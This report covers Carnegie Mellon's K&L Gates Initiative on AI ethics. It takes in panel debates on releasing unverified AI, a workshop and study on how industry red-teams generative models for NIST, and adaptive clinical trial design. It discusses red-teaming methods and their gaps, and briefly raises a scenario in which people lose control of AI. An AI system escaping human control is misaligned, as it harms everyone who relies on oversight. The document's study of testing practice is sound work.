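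On that day's ethics panel, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that rules for managing AI risk depend on being able to measure it. Carnegie Mellon University reported that she hoped for "much more mature analysis" within a year. The public policy panel brought together an official from NIST, the head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and an adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat.

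### Should companies release AI that nobody can fully verify?

The sharpest disagreement came late on the first day, in a session about how AI companies govern themselves. Zico Kolter ran Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, sat on OpenAI's board and led its safety committee. Carol Smith worked at the university's Software Engineering Institute, where she studied how people work with machines.

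Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. Both are difficult with generative AI, which takes almost any request and can answer the same one differently each time. Smith compared releasing such systems to letting unregulated microwave ovens into people's kitchens. People can use a microwave safely without understanding it because regulators limit how much radiation it may leak, but nobody had set a comparable limit for chatbots.

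Kolter thought it did people "a great disservice" to say that AI was "not ready for prime time" until someone could verify it. In an interview with NEXTpittsburgh, he described the possible benefit as an almost unlimited number of scientists working on the hardest problems. On stage, he also gave a competitive reason for trusting OpenAI with the technology, which Robinson-Johnson paraphrased as "If we don't build it, somebody else will."

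That answer seemed to irritate Smith, and it is the weakest part of Kolter's case. It gives a reason to build a system but doesn't show that the builder is trustworthy or that the system is ready for the public. OpenAI could build a model and still hold it back for more testing. The argument also depends on who the "somebody else" is, and speakers that day mostly hinted at China or Musk without naming either as the threat. Trevor Hughes, who heads an association of privacy professionals, asked how anyone could keep a foot on the gas without knowing where the road led.

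Yet Kolter was in some ways the more worried of the two. He asked the audience when AI would be able to do a colleague's whole job. About a third raised their hands for 2030 and another third for 2040, while only a couple thought it would not happen in their lifetimes. He said people at OpenAI would all have chosen 2030 or sooner. Kolter later said the "vast majority" of the audience expected it within 15 years, but the show of hands was about two-thirds. His argument does not depend on the exact share. He thought people who expect such a change so soon should be preparing for it, and that they were not.

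Kolter also said, to nervous laughter, that killing everyone would be "very hard". He did see a "very high chance" of a disaster in which large numbers could die, but only if people had already lost control of AI. He compared such a disaster to an entire nation permanently losing its power supply. He did not want people to think about catastrophe constantly, but he wanted governments and other communities to take it seriously.

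Smith was frustrated by talk of an approaching science-fiction future. She regarded AI systems as tools that could do great good, perhaps even cure cancer, but could also add to the risks of whatever situation people used them in. Her remedy was that AI "should have an off button." She expected AI to create many jobs as well as destroy some, partly because systems with unpredictable output need people to watch them and step in when they go wrong.

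The two worried about different failures. An off button and a human supervisor protect well against a tool whose mistakes people can see. They help much less in Kolter's scenario, where people can no longer intervene. But his scenario strengthens the case for testing before release, since a mistake there might be impossible to undo. His view of chatbots also supports such testing. The immediate harm that worried him most was people's emotional bonds with them, "because we don't know the effect".

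Some speakers argued that safety measures can make faster progress possible, much as brakes let people trust cars at today's speeds. The comparison works best for faults that engineers know how to prevent. It also assumes that someone is willing to use the brakes. Kolter declined to tell Robinson-Johnson whether he had slowed any particular OpenAI project, which left an important question unanswered in a session on how companies govern themselves.

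Terry Faber, a 24-year-old in a Pause AI polo shirt, belonged to a network of about 2,700 people who want to slow AI development. He said he was losing sleep over how companies were building AI. He doubted that Musk or OpenAI's leaders would listen to everyone affected, and he wanted more accountability.

Smith admired his commitment but rejected a pause, which she said "gives a lead to the organizations that have all the resources". This is a good objection to a voluntary pause that only the more careful developers observe, but it is less convincing against a binding one that would stop the richest companies too. She was cautious about putting untested systems into use, but did not want research to stop.

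### Companies and workplaces

The second day covered how organisations use AI. Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company oversees riskier uses more closely and counts social harms among the risks. When someone asked whether pursuing profit could lead to unethical behaviour, she replied that good governance is "just good business". She added that academia, governments and civil society must also play a part. This matters because outside pressure is most needed when good governance costs a company money.

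Shiv Rao, a cardiologist who founded the medical AI company Abridge, was optimistic about AI. His father had retired because he couldn't type fast enough, and Rao thought Abridge's software would have kept him in practice. Rao still expected "the right kind of friction" in medicine, where mistakes are more serious than in poster design. Sarah Fox, who studies hotel and transport workers, argued that workers should be central to developing the systems they will use.

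Marsha Lovett, who oversees teaching innovation at Carnegie Mellon, distinguished performance from learning. A trainee may do a task better with AI and learn nothing from it, so an employer who measures only the finished work could miss the problem. One of Fox's collaborators had worked with Microsoft on research that, according to Robinson-Johnson, linked over-reliance on AI to cognitive decline. The paper had attracted some attention online, but Crampton had not heard of it.

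After the conference, the university said it would publish a summary of the discussions on the initiative's website. In late November 2026, the summary was still not on the programme's home page or in its list of past events. Carnegie Mellon University's *Generative AI* has recordings of the sessions, with a sentence or so about each. The recordings are valuable, but a policymaker who wants the arguments about AI governance has to watch two days of video or rely on newspaper reports.

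### Medicine in 2026

The initiative limited its fourth conference to one day and one field, medicine. Researchers had published a great deal on medical AI, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* raised doubts about the quality of some of this work and its value to patients. The aim was to examine where AI had helped, where it had fallen short, and how to make care safer and fairer.

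Halamka, the keynote speaker, is an emergency physician who has worked on health information systems for more than 40 years. He runs the Mayo Clinic Platform, which connects software developers with hospitals and medical data. Derek Angus, a critical care specialist at the University of Pittsburgh, moderated his session. Four panels made up the rest of the programme.

| Session | Speakers |
|---|---|
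| Special challenges in developing AI for health care | Hana El-Samad (Altos Labs), Kadija Ferryman (Johns Hopkins) |
| Promoting benefit and avoiding harm | S. Matthew Liao (New York University), Brad Malin (Vanderbilt), Jenna Wiens (Michigan) |
| Making AI that works for everyone | Judy Wawira Gichoya (Emory), Sharona Hoffman (Case Western Reserve) |
| Responsibility and accountability | Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo (JAMA), Megan Palmer (ARPA-H, a US health research agency) |

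The speakers suited these concerns. Gichoya, a radiologist, tests medical AI for bias and checks how it performs in real hospitals. Ferryman studies how adjusting medical measurements by race can affect health inequalities. Bibbins-Domingo edits a leading medical journal, so she directly influences which studies doctors see.

What they said is not yet on the public record. Eighteen days after the event, Carnegie Mellon was still inviting people to register for it on the initiative's home page. The conference page had no recordings, and there appear to have been no press reports.

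### Changing subjects and the firm's part

Over eight years the conferences moved from broad questions about AI and robots to the governance of generative AI, and then to a single profession, medicine, in 2026. Horvitz had discussed medicine in his lecture at the first conference, and the topic returned in 2023 and 2025. The 2026 focus also fits London's background in medical research ethics. Community leaders have not had a panel of their own since 2023, although Fox spoke about workers in 2025.

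People from K&L Gates spoke at the first three conferences. James Segerdahl, the firm's global managing partner, spoke at the opening in 2018 about the ethical choices facing policymakers. David Lehman, a partner, spoke for the firm in 2023 and 2025. Also in 2025, Carolyn Austin, its director of practice innovation, discussed lawyers' own use of AI. She said that lawyers must protect clients' secrets and supervise colleagues who use the technology, but that they "can't opt out" because they must also understand it well enough to be competent.

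Mike Doyle, the former congressman who works on government affairs for the firm, had the most sensitive role. He spoke on a panel about AI governance in 2023 and moderated the panel on government policy in 2025. By then he also belonged to Pittsburgh's AI Strike Team, a group of public and private leaders who want to make the city the centre of the world's AI economy. He told NEXTpittsburgh that AI would create jobs and that the region's natural gas and rivers made it a good place for data centres.

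The Sociable suspected in 2016 that the firm would use the conference to influence policy. Doyle's role gives that suspicion some support, because a moderator can steer a discussion by choosing the questions. But the people answering Doyle's questions came from a federal agency, an advocacy group and a Senate office, and none represented an AI company. In 2026 the university listed nobody from K&L Gates among the speakers or moderators.

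## Workshops, reports and joint work with other Carnegie Mellon groups

Between conferences, the initiative has helped run smaller meetings for specialists, usually with partners. The main ones were a February 2024 workshop in Pittsburgh on testing generative AI, a meeting in Washington seven weeks later on how to evaluate it, and an April 2025 meeting in Cambridge, England, on clinical trial design. Carnegie Mellon University also lists a 2023 tutorial on governance and accountability at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and a panel on AI in medicine.

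Several of the partners share leaders with the initiative, so it can be hard to tell which group is responsible for which work. The Block Center has its own Responsible AI Initiative, which Technical.ly reported at its launch aims to turn research into policy and social benefit. Its leaders include Heidari and Rayid Ghani, who co-chaired the 2023 conference. London is the Block Center's chief ethicist and also directs the university's Center for Ethics and Policy, according to Sunnylands' *Alex John London*.

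NIST is the most important outside partner. In July 2023 the Responsible AI Initiative hosted a workshop on applying NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The Block Center promised to fund faculty projects that grew out of the workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*. The K&L Gates Initiative includes the workshop in its news, but its only visible connection to the event is Heidari, who helped organise it.

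In September 2024 Carnegie Mellon University announced that NIST had awarded it $6 million for AIMSEC, a joint centre on testing and evaluating AI. The American Bazaar reported that Ramayya Krishnan, then dean of Heinz College, became the centre's lead research coordinator. Krishnan had also been faculty director of the Block Center, a key partner in AIMSEC. The federal award is separate from K&L Gates's gift.

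### Red-teaming and the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that mentioned red-teaming eight times. The order defined red-teaming as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, such as discriminatory output or openness to misuse, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. NIST had until 26 July 2024 to write guidelines.

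The K&L Gates Initiative and the Responsible AI Initiative held their workshop on 23 February 2024 to help NIST with this task. (The event's web page gives the year as 2025.) Elham Tabassi, who became chief technology officer of the new US AI Safety Institute that month, explained what the order required of NIST. The panellists came from universities and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Abridge and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hosts summarised the day in a white paper, *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2024).

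Heidari argued that the order's definition failed to settle who should do the testing, what they should look for, or what should happen when they found something. Her evidence came from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry practice. She wrote it with four others, including Wesley Deng, who later won a Presidential Fellowship.

The researchers searched public reports and news stories for recent exercises and found six. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested Gopher, and Anthropic tested two versions of Claude. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where visitors tried out various models. The researchers acknowledge that six publicised cases cannot represent the whole industry, since companies may do other tests that they never disclose.

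Some of the exercises tested for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, but more of them tested for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some organisations did a single round of tests, while others used the first round to decide what to examine next. The choice of testers greatly affected what they could find.

| Testers | Time and access | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers or visitors to an event | About 30 to 50 minutes a task, with no access to the model's inner workings | Risks that take longer to uncover |
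| Chosen experts | Fewer limits on time, and sometimes a version without safety features | Risks outside the chosen experts' fields |
| Other language models | Limited mainly by computing power, usually with full access to the model | Kinds of offensive content missing from the data used to recognise it |

Developers often gave testers broad instructions, hoping they would explore widely. But when time was short, some testers kept returning to whichever type of harmful output was easiest to produce.

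Outsiders could learn only a limited amount from the results. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to a full published dataset, which contained 38,961 attempts. None of the organisations published the complete cost, which would have helped independent groups judge whether they could afford similar tests.

Feffer and colleagues warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They still saw value in the method, since in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But no developer withheld a model because of the findings. That could be reasonable if the developers fixed the problems first, but they often published too little about the fixes for anyone else to check.

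The study also surveyed 104 research papers, and its conclusions from them are less convincing. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. They concluded that too much effort was going into the disputed harms. However, a count of papers is a rough measure of effort, and people who disagree about the boundaries of hate speech may still agree that the worst of it does serious damage.

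### Questions for a red team

At the workshop, Heidari proposed questions that organisers should answer before, during and after a test. A bank red-teaming its customer-service chatbot, for example, would first decide whether to test the underlying language model or the whole service, including its safety filters. It would then specify the threat and the weakness it was looking for, such as the chatbot revealing another customer's details. It would also explain its choice of testers and decide what would count as success.

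During the test, the bank would track the testers' instructions, methods and access to the model, and ask whether they had as much time and computing power as a real adversary. Afterwards, it would decide who could read and verify the report, and judge the test by the criteria it had set at the start. It would also plan a "blue team" exercise, in which people propose ways to reduce the risks. The study's longer list of questions also covers how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible for making the fixes.

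The question about success is probably the most important. If the testers find nothing, the chatbot may be safe, or the testers may have had too little time. A bank that set no standard in advance could choose the more flattering explanation.

The white paper reached five conclusions:

- Effective red-teaming needs a working definition that covers its components, scope and limits.
- Researchers and companies should move towards common standards and best practices.
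- The backgrounds and expertise of the red team matter.
- Red-teaming should address the broader system, as opposed to individual components.
- Market forces and regulation will influence how people do red-teaming.

Most of these are hard to disagree with, which makes them less useful to a standards body than Heidari's questions. The fourth goes further than the discussion did. The industry panel wanted companies to test whole systems as well as individual models, and the policy panel also favoured testing both. Testing both is better, because a fault in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it.

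Some of the panellists' suggestions were more specific than the conclusions. One panellist wanted legislation to standardise rigorous testing. The policy panel discussed a central organisation for reporting problems with AI, similar to the emergency response teams that handle computer security flaws. The research panel raised the psychological distress that testers may suffer from seeing extreme material. Carnegie Mellon did not attribute views to individual panellists, so readers cannot tell whether the call for legislation came from someone whose company would have to comply.

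### What happened to the order and the guidance

NIST published guidance on generative AI on the day of the deadline, 26 July 2024, as a companion to its risk framework. The guidance covers red-teaming and other forms of testing, and links the quality of red-teaming results to the team's background and expertise. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This ended the order's instructions to NIST but did not itself withdraw the guidance, which had always been voluntary. Later that year, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

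NIST's guidance on who should be on red teams resembles the white paper's, and Tabassi attended the workshop, so NIST could hear the arguments directly. But NIST was also consulting the public and working with a consortium of more than 200 organisations, and other researchers had already argued for testing by diverse groups. The resemblance is therefore only weak evidence that the workshop influenced NIST.

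AIMSEC is a clearer sign that the university and NIST kept working on the subject. Carnegie Mellon University's *Our Approach* describes AIMSEC's four-phase evaluation method, in which developers define the system's purpose and context, test the model on existing data, red-team it with technical and subject experts, and then study its effects in real use. This fits Heidari's warning that red-teaming should not replace a full programme of risk management. However, the university was already working with NIST on AI risk before the workshop, so AIMSEC might well have adopted the same method anyway.

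### The Washington meeting

On 15 April 2024 the initiative sponsored and helped organise a meeting at Georgetown University's law school on "the good, the bad and the hype" in evaluating generative AI. Its partners were the law school, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, and the GenLaw Center, which works on generative AI and law. Katherine Lee of Google DeepMind, a panellist at the February workshop, ran the GenLaw Center.

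The meeting covered more of Biden's order than the February workshop had. Its themes were privacy, tracing a model's output back to its training data, marking content to show where it came from, and trust and safety. Officials from the US Copyright Office, the Federal Trade Commission and the American and British AI safety institutes reported on their work.

Zachary Lipton, another author of the red-teaming study, gave the main talk. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Convenes Experts in Evaluating Generative AI*, he thought binding rules would either contain only the bare essentials and do too little for safety or usefulness, or be full of requirements that did not apply to most products. He wanted "real, practical guidance with teeth" instead.

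This is a strong argument against a single set of rules for every use of generative AI, but a weaker one against rules for particular uses. A health regulator could require tests of software that writes medical notes without requiring them of software that writes advertisements. Lipton also had a stake in the question as chief technology officer of Abridge, which makes medical software. Guidance is effective only if someone can enforce it, which would make it similar to the binding rules he was worried about.

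The university said policy briefs from the meeting were "forthcoming". The initiative's events page links only to a synopsis and a schedule, but one of the partners may have published the briefs elsewhere. Without the briefs, a policymaker who missed the meeting has little information about it beyond the university's news story.

### Clinical trials that change as they go

The Cambridge meeting moved the initiative further from AI and closer to London's work on medical research. It was the idea of Sofía Villar, a statistician at the MRC Biostatistics Unit, which hosted the meeting. She wanted statisticians and ethicists to discuss adaptive trials together. In an adaptive trial, researchers plan in advance how they will change the study in response to its incoming data. They might recruit more people or drop a treatment that is doing badly.

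The open day, on 24 April 2025, drew more than 120 people by the host's count and 113 by the organisers' later count. The speakers included American, British and European drug regulators and an official from the World Health Organization. A smaller group met the next day to draft a policy document, according to *Ethics and Innovative Clinical Trial Designs*, from the International Centre for Mathematical Sciences (ICMS). *Adaptive versus Fixed Designs in Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges ICMS and the K&L Gates Initiative as the meeting's sponsors.

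That paper was an early version of the meeting's main result, which 28 authors, including London and Villar, published in the journal *Clinical Trials* in August 2026. It concerns confirmatory trials, the large and expensive studies that provide the main evidence on whether a treatment works. Many researchers regard a fixed design, in which nothing changes once the trial starts, as the "gold standard". *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither fixed nor adaptive designs should be the default, and that researchers should justify whichever they choose.

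They judge a design by three ethical aims: producing knowledge that improves care, sparing participants avoidable harm, and using scarce money and staff well. A fixed trial can fail on all three if its planners made a wrong assumption. For example, planners often assume a value for the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose researchers are testing a blood-pressure drug against a placebo and want to detect an average difference, d, of 5 points. They expect a standard deviation, σ, of 10. They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the usual 5 percent limit on false positives, a standard formula, which Select Statistics also uses, gives the number of people needed in each group:

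n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 2 × 100 × 7.84 ÷ 25 ≈ 63

The trial therefore recruits 126 people. But the true standard deviation turns out to be 13, so the real difference is harder to pick out from the variation between patients. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the trial's actual power is approximately:

power = Φ(d ÷ (σ√(2/n)) − 1.96) = Φ(2.16 − 1.96) ≈ 58%

The chance of missing a drug that works has risen from 20 percent to 42 percent. Restoring the planned power would take about 106 people in each group, or 86 more in all.

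In a fixed trial, the researchers would stop at 126 people and might not get a clear answer. In an adaptive trial, they could plan to check the standard deviation at that point and recruit more people if necessary. They can check it without knowing who received the drug, which reduces the risk that early results will influence how they run the rest of the trial. Extra recruitment costs money, though, so a funder who can pay for only 126 people gains much less from the adaptive plan.

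Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. Teaching notes from the University of North Carolina at Greensboro cite a 2003 finding by Vickers that 80 percent of the trials examined had planned for too small a standard deviation. Baas and colleagues point to a review of medical evidence in which most of the summaries relied entirely on trials with too little power. They concede that the causes varied and that nobody knows how many of those trials were meant to be confirmatory.

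They also argue that rules set in advance for stopping a trial early can spare participants an inferior treatment without leaving a committee to improvise. They add that researchers can plan a series of trials together, as in RECOVERY, a large trial that tested many COVID-19 treatments. Finally, they argue that requiring a justification for every design guards against choosing one out of habit or because it is fashionable.

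### Reservations and replies

Adaptive designs have serious drawbacks, many of which Baas and colleagues discuss. Results must arrive quickly enough for researchers to act on them. Checking the data more often creates more chances for early results to leak and bias the trial. If patients' prospects change during a long study, the analysis can become much harder. Stopping early can make a treatment's effect look larger or smaller than it is, and a sponsor may stop before others have the data they need. Complex trials require experienced statisticians and capable oversight committees, so a fixed design may be the better choice in a poorer country.

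Three statisticians, Colin Begg, Stephen Senn and Janet Wittes, wrote commentaries on the paper. Part of the dispute was about terminology. *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Begg thought truly fixed trials were so rare that criticising them was attacking a "straw man", since it is already common to plan early checks that could stop a trial. *Rejoinder* cites a review that found only 74 such designs among 54,752 registered trials. It also cites an older review in which 576 of 1,772 published trials, about a third, had a monitoring committee or an early look at the data, which gives Begg's view some support.

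The ethical disagreement was about response-adaptive randomisation, in which new participants become more likely to receive whichever treatment is doing better. Begg called this "explicitly unethical". Baas and colleagues think his objection depends on the idea that researchers may assign treatments by chance only while experts are evenly divided over which is better, and should stop randomising patients altogether once they have grounds to favour one.

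They reply that experts are rarely split equally, even at the start of a trial. Suppose 40 percent of them prefer a treatment. If those doctors may ethically prescribe it to their own patients, it cannot be wrong for a trial to give participants some chance of receiving it. This is a good answer while a reasonable minority still supports the treatment. But support may shrink as results come in, and someone must then decide when the minority is no longer reasonable.
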